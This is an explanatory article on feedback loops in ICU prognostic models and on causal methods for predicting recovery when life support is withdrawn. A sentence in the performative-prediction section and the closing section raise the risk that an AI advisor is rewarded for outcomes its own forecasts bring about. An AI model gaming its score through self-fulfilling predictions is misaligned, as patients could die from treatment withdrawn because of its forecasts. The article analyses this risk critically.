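In one hospital, the alert leads to early specialist treatment, which halves the number of deaths. In the other, doctors respond to the alert by limiting treatment for half of the patients if the predicted risk is below 60%, and for three-quarters if it is 60% or higher. For simplicity, we assume that doctors choose these patients at random, that all of them die, and that 40% of the others die, as before.

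| Year | Predicted risk, alert adds treatment | Deaths | Predicted risk, alert limits treatment | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | – | 40 | – | 40 |
| 1 | 40% | 20 | 40% | 70 |
| 2 | 20% | 40 | 70% | 85 |
| 3 | 40% | 20 | 85% | 85 |

Where the alert adds treatment, the model predicts 40 deaths in the first year, but only 20 patients die. Retraining lowers the prediction to 20%, which is too low for an alert, so doctors go back to ordinary care and 40 patients die in the second year. Retraining then raises the prediction again, and the cycle repeats. The predictions are wrong every year, and 20 more patients die every second year because retraining stopped alerts that were working.

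Where the alert leads to limited treatment, the predictions become more accurate each year. By the third year the model predicts 85 deaths and 85 patients die, so further retraining changes nothing. With full treatment, 45 of those 85 patients would have survived.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025), a review in *The Lancet Digital Health*, calls a loop positive if it reinforces the original prognosis, producing a self-fulfilling prophecy. In a negative loop, successful treatment makes the model's prediction look wrong. The terms describe the direction of the effect, not whether patients benefit, so a positive loop can lead to patients' deaths.

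A hospital that judges models only by whether their predictions come true would keep the harmful one and might drop the useful one, a mistake an expert warned of in a comment published by the Science Media Centre. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) argue that the better a model and the resulting treatment work, the faster the model will appear to deteriorate, and that refitting it may not be the best response. Relying on the AUC would not be safe either, because van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that it can rise while a model does harm.

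Real loops should be weaker than those in the table, because doctors do not limit treatment at random. If the 50 patients whose treatment they limited in the first year had included all 40 who would have died anyway, deaths would have risen to 50 instead of 70.

### Simulating false alarms that come true

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated a positive feedback loop using the records of about 31,000 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital, roughly 10% of whom died. They assumed that when the model wrongly predicts death, doctors who trust it switch to palliative care and the patient dies. They therefore changed that patient's label from survival to death before retraining the model. They changed no labels when the model missed a death, because a patient who will die despite treatment dies whether or not the model predicts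 it.

One experiment used a logistic regression model with its alarm threshold set so that 20% of survivors would set off a false alarm. With repeated updates, the false-positive rate kept rising while the AUC stayed about the same. The model still ranked patients in roughly the same order, but more and more survivors scored above the threshold.

This happened even though Adam and colleagues reset the threshold after every update to bring the false-positive rate back to 20%. A simple calculation shows why that fails. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients would survive with treatment, and the model wrongly flags 180 of them (20%), all of whom die. The hospital then records 720 survivors, none of whom were flagged, so it sees a false-positive rate of zero. It lowers the threshold until the model flags 20% of the 720, or another 144. The model now flags 324 of the 900 patients who could survive (36%).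 Repeating this with the next 1,000 patients raises the figure to 49%. Adam and colleagues mixed the new records with the original, uncorrupted ones, which slows this process.

How quickly a model degrades depends heavily on the amount of original data. In a test that kept the threshold fixed, the false-positive rate of a model trained on 100 patients rose from 5% to 25% after 40 new patients. For a model trained on 1,000 patients, it was still 5% after 440 new ones.

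Hospitals can't avoid the problem by never updating the model. Adam and colleagues trained a random forest on data from 1996 and 1997 and followed its AUC until 2019. The model they never updated did worse than one they updated every year with correct labels, but better than one they updated with labels the feedback loop had corrupted. Refitting the model only on the most recent year of data, which earlier research had recommended for keeping up with changes in hospital records, was among the worst choices when the loop was present.

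The false-positive rate rose more slowly if doctors followed the model only some of the time. Adam and colleagues also tried making doctors trust the model less as its false-positive rate on the original data rose. This helped with one type of model but not with random forests. Their threshold rose so much that they appeared to be getting better when tested on the original data, so doctors trusted them more.

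Adam and colleagues call their study a worst-case analysis. Few doctors would give palliative care to every patient a model flags, and some patients would survive it. But the simulation treats the original labels as correct, although some of the recorded deaths probably followed decisions to limit treatment. A real model could therefore start out with some of the bias that the simulation adds later.

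### Simulating alarms that save lives

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated the negative loop with data from 130,000 patients in two American hospital systems. They divided the records into ten periods, retrained a model that predicted death in intensive care after each one, and set the alarm threshold each time to catch 90% of deaths. In the mildest version, 5% of the model's correct alarms prevented the death, so the database recorded survivors whose data looked like those of dying patients.

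| | Model with no effect on care | 5% of correct alarms prevent death |
|---|---|---|
| AUC after one retraining | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Survivors with no false alarm, after one retraining | 44% | 27% |
| Survivors with no false alarm, average of all retrainings | 60% | 48% |

The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk, as in the hospital where the alert added treatment.

These are large effects for such a small change in the labels, and prevented deaths may not account for all of them. The simulation also assumed that doctors neglected 1% of the patients whom the model correctly rated as safe, and that those patients died. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die without the model's help. The model catches 90 of them, and treatment saves four or five. It also correctly rates 396 of the 900 survivors as safe, and about four of those die of neglect. Neglect therefore changes almost as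 many labels as successful treatment. Each death from neglect probably also damages the model more than each prevented death, because a model that still has to catch 90% of deaths must flag many healthy-looking people to find a few more.

The results for more effective alarms support the same conclusion. When the share of correct alarms that prevented a death rose from 5% to 50%, the average share of survivors with no false alarm fell only from 48% to 41%. However, Vaid and colleagues report that retraining harms the model even without neglect, so neglect cannot be the whole explanation.

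One model can also bias the data used to train another. Vaid and colleagues simulated the use of a model that warns of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that can lead to death, and trained a new model to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the original training data, 404 had followed a kidney injury within 72 hours. If half of the kidney model's correct alarms prevented a death, the training data contained 185 fewer deaths. The new model's AUC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, but the share of survivors with no false alarm fell from 63% to 54%. The team building the new model might not know that the hospital had used the earlier one.

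Two models used at the same time can interfere with each other more directly, because acting on one model's prediction changes the patient's condition and makes the other model's prediction out of date. This affected about 1% of predictions when doctors acted on 10% of correct alarms, and more than a quarter when they acted on 75%.

Both teams tried removing the affected patients before retraining. In the simulation by Adam and colleagues, dropping everyone the model had flagged worked almost as well as removing exactly the false labels. Vaid and colleagues found that dropping patients whose doctors had acted on an alarm only partly restored performance. Dropping patients also removes many of the sickest people from the data and requires the hospital to know whose care the model changed. Vaid and colleagues therefore recommend that hospitals start recording when and how doctors act on predictions.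 Without these records, a hospital might have to exclude every patient with an alarm.

### Performative prediction and the meaning of stability

Perdomo and colleagues (2020) introduced the term "performative prediction" for predictions that change the outcomes they are meant to predict. In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020), Liley, Emerson and colleagues worked out what happens when a hospital repeatedly replaces a model that has this effect with one trained on the latest data.

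Let p₀ be the first model's prediction for a certain kind of patient, and let h(p) be the death rate that results when doctors act on a prediction of p. If each new model fits the latest records perfectly, then

pₙ₊₁ = h(pₙ)

A prediction p is stable if h(p) = p, meaning that acting on it produces the death rate it predicts. Liley and colleagues assume that the patients and the doctors' behaviour stay the same from round to round, and that higher predictions lead to more treatment, which lowers the risk. Under these assumptions, exactly one prediction is stable. If a one-point rise in the prediction near that value lowers the death rate by a point or more, the predictions end up swinging between two values. If doctors and patients respond mildly enough, the predictions converge.

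These assumptions do not hold when clinicians limit treatment for patients with a high predicted risk of death, because higher predictions then lead to more deaths. Retraining the model on those deaths raises its predictions again, as in the hospital that limited treatment, until the predictions level off.

A stable prediction need not be good for patients, even when the treatment works. Suppose that 40% of patients die under ordinary care, and that a prediction of p leads to enough extra treatment to prevent a fraction p of those deaths:

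h(p) = 0.4 × (1 − p)

The first model predicts 40%, doctors prevent 40% of the deaths, and 24 of 100 patients die. The retrained model predicts 24%, so doctors treat less intensively and 30 die. The predictions then settle at 28.6%, where the model is perfectly calibrated and about 29 patients die each year. If the hospital had kept the first model, which looked badly wrong, only 24 would have died. However, a hospital may not be able to afford the extra treatment for everyone. Liley and colleagues therefore ask how to prevent the most bad outcomes with limited resources, and they give a counterexample showing that retraining until the predictions settle does not generally achieve this.

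Perdomo and colleagues distinguish a stable model from an optimal one, which has the lowest prediction error once each model's effect on the data is included. An optimal model in this sense can be worse for patients than a stable one. In the hospital that limits treatment, the stable prediction of 85% has a Brier score of 0.13. If a prediction of certain death led doctors to limit treatment for all 100 patients, everyone would die and the Brier score would be a perfect zero. The same danger arises if developers reward an AI advisor for results its advice helped cause.

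Retraining can also make a better type of model look worse. In an artificial example, Liley and colleagues started with a crude model that sorted people into two risk groups. Its predictions were off by 12 percentage points on average. A logistic regression model trained on data from before anyone acted on predictions was off by only 6 points, but one trained after people had acted on the crude model's predictions was off by 20. This was probably because the crude model caused treatment to change suddenly at the border between its two groups, and logistic regression could not reproduce that sudden change. A hospital comparing the 12-point and 20-point errors might keep the crude model.

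### Evidence from models in use

In all of these simulations, researchers chose how doctors and patients respond, so the results do not show how strong the loops are in real hospitals. There appears to be little direct evidence that a deployed model changed the data later used to retrain it, partly because hospitals have few such models to study. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* reports that the use of these models remains limited and that there is little evidence they improve outcomes.

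*Clinical Implementation of Predictive Models Embedded within Electronic Health Record Systems*, a systematic review of 44 studies of models in use in intensive care and other settings, provides some indirect evidence. Outcomes improved in 22 studies, did not improve in 10, and were not evaluated in the other 12. If the models caused even some of these improvements, they also changed the records that hospitals would use to retrain them. But the hospitals may have improved care in other ways at the same time, and successful projects are probably more likely to be published.

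A fall in a deployed model's accuracy is also weak evidence of a loop, because many other things can cause it. Vaid and colleagues mention a sepsis model that a hospital switched off after the COVID-19 pandemic changed its mix of patients. *Validation is not enough*, a study of clinical AI after deployment, describes such deterioration as common but says researchers do not yet understand well which causes matter most in routine use.

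A hospital should usually retrain a model on recent data if the hospital's patients have changed, but doing so can make the model worse if the model's predictions have changed how doctors treat patients. Liley and colleagues point out that telling these two situations apart usually requires measuring patients' condition more often, including after doctors have responded to the prediction.

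## Estimating what would have happened if treatment had continued

Families deciding about life support need to know how likely the patient is to recover if treatment continues, given what doctors know now. In the notation used earlier, this probability is P(Y(1) = 1 | X), where X contains only information available when the doctor makes the prediction. Most methods estimate it by using patients whose treatment continued as stand-ins for similar patients who underwent withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy (WLST).

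Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2023), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, list three conditions for this to work. Two of them, positivity and no unmeasured confounding, came up in the example of the hundred comatose patients. The third, consistency, means that the outcome of a patient whose treatment continued is the outcome Y(1) that the prediction refers to. Consistency fails if "continued treatment" covers several different kinds of care. One patient may receive dialysis and every useful antibiotic, while another stays on a ventilator with an order not to treat the next infection. If the database records A = 1 for both, a model trained on these data predicts recovery under an unknown mixture of the two.

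### Three ways to get from 11% back to 26%

In the example, doctors continued treatment for 20 of the 40 milder patients, and 10 of those 20 recovered. They also continued treatment for 10 of the 60 severe patients, and one of those 10 recovered. The recovery rate in the database is 11%, but 26% of patients would have recovered if doctors had continued treatment for everyone.

Inverse probability weighting starts with the doctors' decisions. The researcher estimates each patient's propensity score, e(X), which is the probability that doctors continue treatment for such a patient. The researcher then keeps only the patients whose treatment continued and counts each of them 1/e(X) times:

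P(Y(1) = 1) = average over all patients of A × Y / e(X)

The propensity score is 20/40 for milder patients and 10/60 for severe ones, so each milder patient counts twice and each severe patient six times. The 10 recoveries among milder patients become 20, and the single recovery among severe patients becomes 6, for a total of 26 out of 100.

Outcome modelling starts with recovery instead. The researcher fits a model, m(X), to the patients whose treatment continued, uses it to predict recovery for all 100 patients, and averages the predictions:

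P(Y(1) = 1) = average over all patients of m(X), where m(X) = P(Y = 1 | A = 1, X)

This is the simplest case of the g-formula. Here m(X) is 50% for the 40 milder patients and 10% for the 60 severe ones, so its average over all 100 patients is again 26%.

The two methods agree exactly because the example has only two kinds of patient. When patients differ in fifty characteristics, researchers have to approximate e(X) or m(X) with a statistical model, and either model can be wrong. Boyer and colleagues suggest weighting when more is known about how doctors choose treatment or when the outcome is very rare, and outcome modelling when the process behind the outcome is well understood. Decisions about life support don't clearly fit either description.

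Doubly robust estimation combines the two models. It takes the outcome model's prediction for every patient, then uses the patients whose treatment continued to correct it:

P(Y(1) = 1) = average over all patients of [ m(X) + A × (Y − m(X)) / e(X) ]

Suppose the outcome model ignores severity and predicts a 36.7% chance of recovery for everyone, which is the recovery rate among the 30 patients whose treatment continued. It then predicts 36.7 recoveries in total. Among the 20 milder patients whose treatment continued, it predicts 7.3 recoveries, but 10 recovered. This shortfall of 2.7 counts twice, which adds 5.3 to the total. Among the 10 severe patients whose treatment continued, it predicts 3.7 recoveries, but only one recovered. This excess of 2.7 counts six times, which subtracts 16. The corrected total is 36.7 + 5.3 − 16 = 26.

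| Propensity model | Outcome model | Doubly robust estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Includes severity | Includes severity | 26% |
| Ignores severity | Includes severity | 26% |
| Includes severity | Ignores severity | 26% |
| Ignores severity | Ignores severity | 37% |

The researcher therefore needs to get only one of the two models right. But both models use the same recorded characteristics, so having two doesn't help if the database lacks something that influenced the doctors' decisions.

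The prognostic model can use fewer characteristics than the correction does. Suppose doctors want a prediction in the emergency room, before anyone knows how severe the injury is. The model must then give all 100 patients the same prediction. If a researcher fits it to the 30 patients whose treatment continued, it predicts 37%. If the researcher also weights those patients by severity, it predicts 26%, even though severity is not one of its inputs.

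Including extra characteristics in the weights usually does little harm. When withdrawal depended only on age in the simulation by Healy and colleagues, weighting by age and five other characteristics still gave the true recovery rate of 27.5%. But including information from after the decision, such as complications later in the hospital stay, can introduce a new bias.

### Where the corrections break down

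Suppose doctors had withdrawn treatment from all 60 severe patients. These patients' propensity score would be zero, so their weight would be 1/0, which is undefined. An outcome model could still estimate what would have happened to them with continued treatment, but only by extrapolating the trend it found among the milder patients.

Weighting is almost as unreliable if doctors continue treatment for just one of the 60, because that patient then counts 60 times. The estimated recovery rate for the whole hospital is 80% if the patient recovers and 20% if not. Researchers often cap large weights to prevent such swings, but the capped patients then no longer represent everyone they are meant to.

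Unrecorded information is a worse problem because it produces no warning sign, such as an enormous weight. A second hospital could have a database identical to the first one's. In the first hospital, withdrawal was unrelated to prognosis among patients of equal severity, and 15 of the 70 withdrawn patients would have recovered. In the second, doctors relied on signs they never recorded and withdrew treatment only from patients who could not recover. The true recovery rate under continued treatment is 26% in the first hospital and 11% in the second. All three methods give 26% for both, and collecting more records of the same kind would not change that.

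Besides the doctors' skill, the data can omit other influences on treatment decisions, such as a family refusing withdrawal because the patient squeezed someone's hand. Shen and colleagues argue that the assumptions behind these corrections are hard to justify when the outcome is hidden by the same prognostic judgments the model is meant to support.

### What the records show without any assumption about the withdrawn patients

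A researcher can calculate limits on the recovery rate under continued treatment without assuming anything about the 70 patients whose treatment was stopped. The rate is 11% if none of them would have recovered and 81% if all of them would have. The gap between these limits always equals the share of patients whose treatment was stopped, so a larger database from the same hospital would not narrow it.

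Between the bounds, everything depends on one unknown number. Let α be the share of withdrawn patients who would have recovered. Then

recovery rate under continued treatment = 11% + 70% × α

In the first hospital, α is 15/70, or 21%, and the formula gives 26%. In the second, α is zero and the formula gives 11%. A sensitivity analysis repeats the calculation for a range of values of α to show how much the result depends on it.

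A family may need to know only whether the chance of recovery is above some threshold, which can be easier to judge than the exact chance. For severe patients, the recorded recovery rate is 1.7% and doctors stopped treatment for 83%, so the chance under continued treatment is 1.7% + 83% × α, where α is the share of patients whose treatment was stopped who would have recovered if it had continued. Suppose a family would want to continue if the chance were at least 5%. The chance is that high whenever α is 4% or more. Doctors can discuss whether at least one in 25 of the severe patients whose treatment was stopped would have recovered, even if nobody knows the exact figure.

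Evidence about α must come from sources other than the hospital's own outcomes. The matched cardiac arrest cohorts suggested a value of 17% to 18%. The 63.8% from the expert panel of Elmer and colleagues includes patients with as little as a 1% chance of recovery, so it is not an estimate of α.

Callaway and colleagues applied several of these methods to ALPS, a randomized trial of two heart-rhythm drugs and a placebo in cardiac arrest. Santos-Miranda, Glassl and colleagues (2026) summarize the results in *Young ERC Resuscitation Science Masterclass Journal Club article*. Clinicians withdrew treatment from 14% of patients given amiodarone and 14.5% of those given lidocaine, compared with 10.8% of those given the placebo. The standard analysis had found no significant survival benefit from either drug. Optimistic and pessimistic bounds, imputation, weighting and a doubly robust form of weighting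 consistently gave larger estimates of benefit, particularly for amiodarone.

This does not establish that amiodarone works. The drugs may have restarted more hearts in patients who already had severe brain damage, which would lead to more withdrawals among patients who would not have recovered anyway. Santos-Miranda and colleagues also warn against adding withdrawal to a regression as one more characteristic. Withdrawal happens after the drug is given and may be one of the ways the drug affects survival, so adjusting for it can introduce new bias.

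Nearly 94% of hospitalized ALPS patients who underwent WLST died, compared with 28% of those who did not. The formula with α assumes that everyone dies after WLST, so it needs a small adjustment when some patients survive.

### Competing risks and the choice of α

In their 2023 study of EEGs, Shen and colleagues used a competing-risks model, which estimates the probability of each of several events when the first to occur prevents the others from being observed. For each comatose patient, F₁ is the probability that waking comes first, F₂ is the probability that withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy (WLST) is preceded by death from another cause, and F₃ is the probability that WLST comes first. The model updates these probabilities as more of the patient's EEG arrives.

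Of the 922 patients, 271 woke, 189 died of other causes, 432 died after WLST and 30 were still comatose when data collection ended. To predict the probability of waking if nobody withdraws treatment, Shen and colleagues divided F₁ by F₁ + F₂. With the raw totals, this gives 271 / (271 + 189), or 59%.

They point out a serious weakness in this calculation. Suppose doctors can tell perfectly who will wake, and withdraw treatment from everyone who won't. The only patients left are those who wake, so the formula gives every patient a 100% chance. They therefore sketch an alternative:

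P(waking) = F₁ + F₃ × α

This is the same sensitivity formula, with F₁ as the recorded recoveries and F₃ as the withdrawals. Shen and colleagues say that α cannot be estimated in practice, so they tried 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 for an example patient and showed that the prediction became more optimistic as α increased. For the whole group, α = 0 gives a 29% chance of waking and α = 1 gives 76%. If the 17% to 18% from the matched cohorts applied here, the chance would be about 38%, well below the 59% from the first formula.

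The first formula is a special case of the second. Over a long enough period, dividing F₁ by F₁ + F₂ gives the same answer as setting α to the share of non-withdrawn patients who wake. The first formula therefore assumes that withdrawn patients would have woken as often as patients who stayed on treatment and had the same EEG and characteristics. This is the no-unmeasured-confounding condition again, and the formula is too optimistic if doctors have any skill at recognizing hopeless cases beyond what the EEG and characteristics show.

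The second formula has a different problem, which is that Shen and colleagues use the same α for every patient. In the hundred-patient example, half of the milder patients who were withdrawn would have recovered if treatment had continued, compared with a tenth of the severe ones. The overall α of 21% is right on average, but it underestimates recovery for the milder patients and overestimates it for the severe ones.

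| Recovery if treatment continues | Milder | Severe | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound (α = 0) | 25% | 1.7% | 11% |
| Upper bound (α = 1) | 75% | 85% | 81% |
| Same α of 21% for everyone | 36% | 20% | 26% |
| True rate | 50% | 10% | 26% |

The prediction for severe patients is twice as high as it should be. If α is above 70%, severe patients appear more likely to recover than milder ones, only because doctors stopped treatment for more of them. Separate values of α for different kinds of patient would avoid this, and Shen and colleagues suggest relaxing the assumption in future work.

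Accuracy measures cannot show which formula is better. With 12 hours of EEG data, the best model in the study had an AUC of 0.92 for waking within 48 hours. The same kind of model had an AUC of 0.89 when Shen and colleagues treated withdrawal as censoring rather than as an event. But they calculated both figures only from patients who woke or died of other causes, so neither tests the predictions for the 432 patients who underwent WLST.

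### Decisions that doctors make again every day

The methods described so far treat withdrawal as a single decision, but doctors in intensive care reconsider it daily as new results arrive. A researcher who wants to predict recovery from information at admission must still account for these later results, because doctors based their decisions on them.

In the earlier example, 100 patients look identical on arrival, and 20 of them wake within three days. Doctors then stop treatment for 40 of the other 80, and 10 of the 40 still being treated wake later. Counting withdrawals as failures gave a waking rate of 30%, and ordinary censoring gave 40%. Suppose the database also contains an EEG from day three.

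| Day-three EEG | Still comatose | Treatment continued | Woke later | Weight | Weighted number who woke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 40 | 30 | 9 | 1.33 | 12 |
| Unfavourable | 40 | 10 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The weighted total is 16, and adding the 20 who woke early gives 36%. Ordinary censoring gave too optimistic an estimate because most of the patients who remained had a favourable EEG. A doctor could still make the prediction on arrival, since the day-three EEG affects only the weights.

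With a decision every day, the weights multiply. If pₛ is the probability that doctors continue treatment on day s, given everything recorded up to then, a patient still under treatment on day t has the weight

1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)

A patient whose chances of continued treatment were 90%, 80% and 50% on three successive days has a weight of 1 / (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5), or about 2.8. These are called censoring weights because the analysis censors patients on the day their treatment stops and gives more weight to similar patients who remain. Weights can become very large over a long stay, so positivity is harder to satisfy for "continue for four weeks" than for "continue until tomorrow".

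A model fitted to data weighted in this way is called a marginal structural model. It describes how the outcome under a chosen treatment strategy depends on patients' characteristics at the start. The g-formula also has a version for repeated decisions, called sequential g-computation, which works backwards from the last decision. In the example, it predicts a 30% chance of waking for the 40 patients with a favourable EEG and 10% for the other 40. That again gives 16 later awakenings, so 36% of patients wake in total.

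The researcher must also specify which treatment strategy the prediction assumes. *Doubly-robust causal inference for multi-valued treatment regimes with recurrent neural networks* (2026) distinguishes static rules, which fix the treatment from the start, from dynamic rules, which respond to the patient's progress, and stochastic rules, which assign treatment with certain probabilities. For example, "continue treatment for four weeks whatever happens" is a static rule, while "continue unless two unfavourable signs are present after 72 hours" is a dynamic rule and closer to what a hospital would do.

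Target trial emulation is a way to plan such an analysis. Researchers describe the randomized trial they would run to answer the question if it were ethical, including who could join, which strategies it would compare, and when follow-up would start and end. They then imitate that trial with existing records. For life support, the trial might enrol patients still comatose at 72 hours and compare withdrawal within the next two days with continued treatment until day 14.

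Fixing the starting point prevents the timing problem in the matched cardiac arrest cohorts. In an emulated trial that starts on day six, only patients still unconscious on that day could serve as comparisons.

Many patients' records fit more than one strategy at first. For example, the record of a patient who dies on day four, before any decision, fits either strategy. Researchers can copy each patient into every strategy the record fits, censor a copy when the patient departs from that strategy, and weight the copies that remain.

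*A step toward defining optimal liposomal amphotericin B treatment duration* emulated a trial comparing stopping with continuing the drug after 14 days in 62 patients with a dangerous fungal infection of the lungs. Three patients died while still on treatment during the grace period for stopping, and they counted equally in both groups. So few patients stopped at 14 days that weighting could not balance all the patient characteristics between the groups. The estimated death rate was 20% lower with continued treatment, but the confidence interval ran from 71% lower to 99% higher. A careful plan cannot make up for a strategy that hardly any patients followed, and in many hospitals hardly any of the most severely injured patients continue treatment.

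### Checking predictions against outcomes that nobody recorded

A model that predicts recovery under continued treatment needs special validation methods, because the recorded outcomes include the effects of withdrawal. A review cited in *Prediction under interventions* (Keogh and van Geloven, 2023) found that none of 13 studies making such predictions had assessed their performance.

One proposed method is to censor each patient in the test data when their treatment departs from the strategy the model assumes, then weight the remaining patients to represent a group in which everyone followed that strategy. Researchers can then use these weights to calculate calibration, AUC and the Brier score. The weights have to be estimated from the test data because doctors in that setting may make treatment decisions differently from doctors where the model was built.

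For the hundred patients, the earlier "database model" predicted 25% for milder patients and 1.7% for severe ones, while the "recovery model" predicted the true rates of 50% and 10%.

| | Continued patients, unweighted | Continued patients, weighted |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, both models | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Brier score, database model | 0.241 | 0.183 |
| Brier score, recovery model | 0.197 | 0.154 |

The weighted figures match those for outcomes under continued treatment, which a hospital practising WLST cannot observe directly. Calibration also shows that the recovery model is better. The weighted data contain 26 recoveries, exactly the number the recovery model predicts and 2.4 times the number the database model predicts.

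In simulations where the assumptions held, Keogh and van Geloven's method recovered the models' true performance, even when it was poor. An unweighted test on only the patients who followed the strategy made a well-calibrated model look badly calibrated. In simulations that violated one of the assumptions, the method was also biased, but it was closer to the truth than the unweighted test in 58 of 64 comparisons.

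They also tried it on data from 43,190 people who joined the US liver transplant waiting list. The models predicted the risk of dying or becoming too ill for the list within three years. Predicted risk averaged 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one. Calibration was good overall for both predictions, but the models ranked patients by risk much better without a transplant (AUC 0.78) than with one (0.55, barely better than chance). A single overall AUC would not have shown this difference, which matters when deciding who should receive a liver.

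Weighted validation cannot detect a bias that also affects the weights. In the second hospital, where doctors withdrew treatment only from patients who could not recover, the recovery model would pass this test perfectly while predicting 26 recoveries instead of 11.

Boyer and colleagues offer a doubly robust version of the test. It uses one model for the treatment decision and another for the expected size of the prediction error, and gives the right mean squared error if either model is correct. This holds even if the prognostic model is badly specified, so a hospital can use the method to test an older model that ignored treatment. They left doubly robust versions of the AUC and calibration to future work.

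Newer research mostly deals with treatment that changes over time. *Doubly-robust causal inference for multi-valued treatment regimes with recurrent neural networks* combines doubly robust estimation with neural networks that process a patient's history in sequence. *Doubly Robust Learning of Heterogeneous Survival Treatment Effects under Time-Varying Treatments* (2026) estimates how treatment effects on survival differ between patients. These methods reduce the error caused by a badly chosen statistical model, but they still require records of whatever influenced treatment decisions.

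*A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) validates models by estimating when people who began taking a drug such as a statin would have developed the disease without it, then testing the predictions against these estimated times with the usual measures. The method suits drugs that modestly change a person's risk over many years. It is of little use after withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment (WLST), because the patient dies within hours or days and there is no later course of illness to adjust.

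Another approach uses differences in leniency between people who make the same kind of decision. Lakkaraju and colleagues used it to evaluate models, as Shen and colleagues describe in their 2026 paper. In intensive care, some doctors and hospitals rarely withdraw treatment. Their patients' outcomes can help estimate what would have happened to similar patients elsewhere if their treatment had continued.

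### Collecting better data in the first place

These estimates need data on when and why treatment was withdrawn, but studies often don't report even basic facts about withdrawal. Taran, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting practices and impact of withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment on outcomes*, reviewed 69 randomized trials in acute brain injury from leading journals. Only 17 reported how often life-sustaining treatment was withdrawn, 10 gave the reasons and 9 gave the timing.

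The omission matters more for prognosis than for comparing treatments. Suppose a treatment raises the rate of good outcomes from 50% to 60%, and WLST prevents one in ten of those good outcomes in both groups. The trial would then record rates of 45% and 54%. The estimated benefit would shrink only from 10 points to 9, but a prognostic model trained on these data would underestimate the rates of good outcomes by 5 and 6 points.

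Blinding doctors to a new test is the simplest improvement. In *Copeptin as a marker of outcome after cardiac arrest*, researchers measured a hormone-related substance in stored blood only after the trial had ended, so no doctor could act on the result. But blinding only prevents the new test from influencing treatment, and errors from the other tests doctors use can still carry over into the study's results.

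*Early Prediction of Neurological Outcome After Cardiac Arrest*, the plan for an international study, acknowledges this limit. Independent raters will assess brain scans and EEGs without knowing the patient's condition, but the treating doctors will have their own readings of the same tests. Hiding those readings would withhold information that doctors already rely on. The plan therefore includes a blood marker of nerve damage as a second measure of brain injury that does not depend on whether treatment continued. The marker can show how badly the brain was damaged, but not whether a particular patient would have woken.

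Delaying withdrawal by protocol changes patients' actual outcomes. *Fever management with or without a temperature control device*, the protocol for the TEMP-CARE trial, bars doctors from withdrawing life-sustaining treatment on the basis of a presumed poor outcome before a formal assessment at 72 hours. Doctors may withdraw treatment earlier only if they learn of an advance directive or a serious illness that rules out further care, or if several organs have failed irreversibly. An outside physician who doesn't know which trial treatment the patient received makes the assessment but does not recommend whether to withdraw life-sustaining treatment.

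Such a rule gives patients three days to wake and researchers three days of outcomes largely unaffected by pessimism about neurological recovery. Researchers still cannot tell what would have happened later, so they could miss many late recoveries. *Gap Analysis Regarding Prognostication in Neurocritical Care*, a joint statement by two professional societies, names unblinded tests and premature withdrawal of treatment as the two largest gaps in the evidence after cardiac arrest. A study that only blinds test results or only delays withdrawal closes just one of these gaps.

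Cohorts without WLST give the most direct evidence of Y(1), but their weakness is that they leave some patients out. Goetze and colleagues, for example, excluded 39 patients whose treatment stopped within four weeks. Hospitals that practise withdrawal also have some patients whose treatment continues. *Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* mentions patients whose treatment continued despite poor test results and who left hospital in a coma or awake but unresponsive. Long-term follow-up found no unexpected late recovery among them. This is reassuring about patients who are still unconscious at discharge, but it is weaker evidence about a decision on day four because these patients had already had weeks to wake.

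Randomizing doctors' access to a prognostic model shows what happens to patients when doctors have the model, not what would have happened if treatment had continued. No published trial appears to have done this for decisions about withdrawing life-sustaining treatment. The CLEAR trial, described in *Good Outcome Following Attempted Resuscitation Score and Clinical Frailty Scale*, came close. It randomly assigned junior doctors in six Swiss hospitals to training with a decision aid for conversations about resuscitation or to general communication training. Two scores identified patients for whom resuscitation was considered futile, and doctors in the first group learned to hold a different conversation with them. The trial therefore tested a whole approach to these conversations, not the scores alone.

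Randomly giving some doctors access to a model could also provide evidence about α. Suppose 1,000 patients have doctors with access and another 1,000 have doctors without it. Doctors continue treatment for 400 patients in the first group and 300 in the second, and 125 patients recover in the first group and 110 in the second. If access affects recovery only by leading doctors to continue treatment, and never leads them to stop it, then 15 of the 100 extra patients kept on treatment recovered. This gives an estimate of 15% for α among patients whose doctors would continue treatment only with the model. The estimate does not apply to patients whose treatment every doctor would have stopped.

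The methods of analysis compare as follows.

| Method | What it assumes | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse probability weighting | The records explain who had treatment withdrawn, and every kind of patient sometimes continues | A few patients with huge weights decide the result |
| Outcome modelling | The same, and the model of recovery is correct | The model extrapolates to patients whose treatment never continues |
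| Doubly robust estimation | The same as weighting, but only one of its two models has to be correct | Both models lack the same unrecorded sign |
| Bounds | Withdrawal always leads to death | The range is too wide to guide a decision |
| Sensitivity analysis with α | The true α lies within the range tried | A single α makes severe cases look too hopeful |
| Competing risks, assuming no withdrawal | Withdrawn patients would have woken as often as similar patients who continued | Predictions are too optimistic if doctors recognize hopeless cases |
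| Censoring weights over time | The records include what doctors knew at each decision | Later test results are missing |
| Target trial emulation | The same, and enough patients follow each strategy | Hardly anyone follows one of the strategies |
| Weighted validation | The weights are correct in the test data | A model passes because the weights share its bias |

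## Grading an AI advisor by outcomes that its advice changes

A hospital that uses an AI advisor will want to check the advisor's forecasts against what happened to patients, and perhaps train it on the results. Weather forecasters improve this way because their forecasts don't affect the weather. But a forecast that a comatose patient will not recover can lead to withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy (WLST). When the patient then dies, the forecast is scored as highly accurate.

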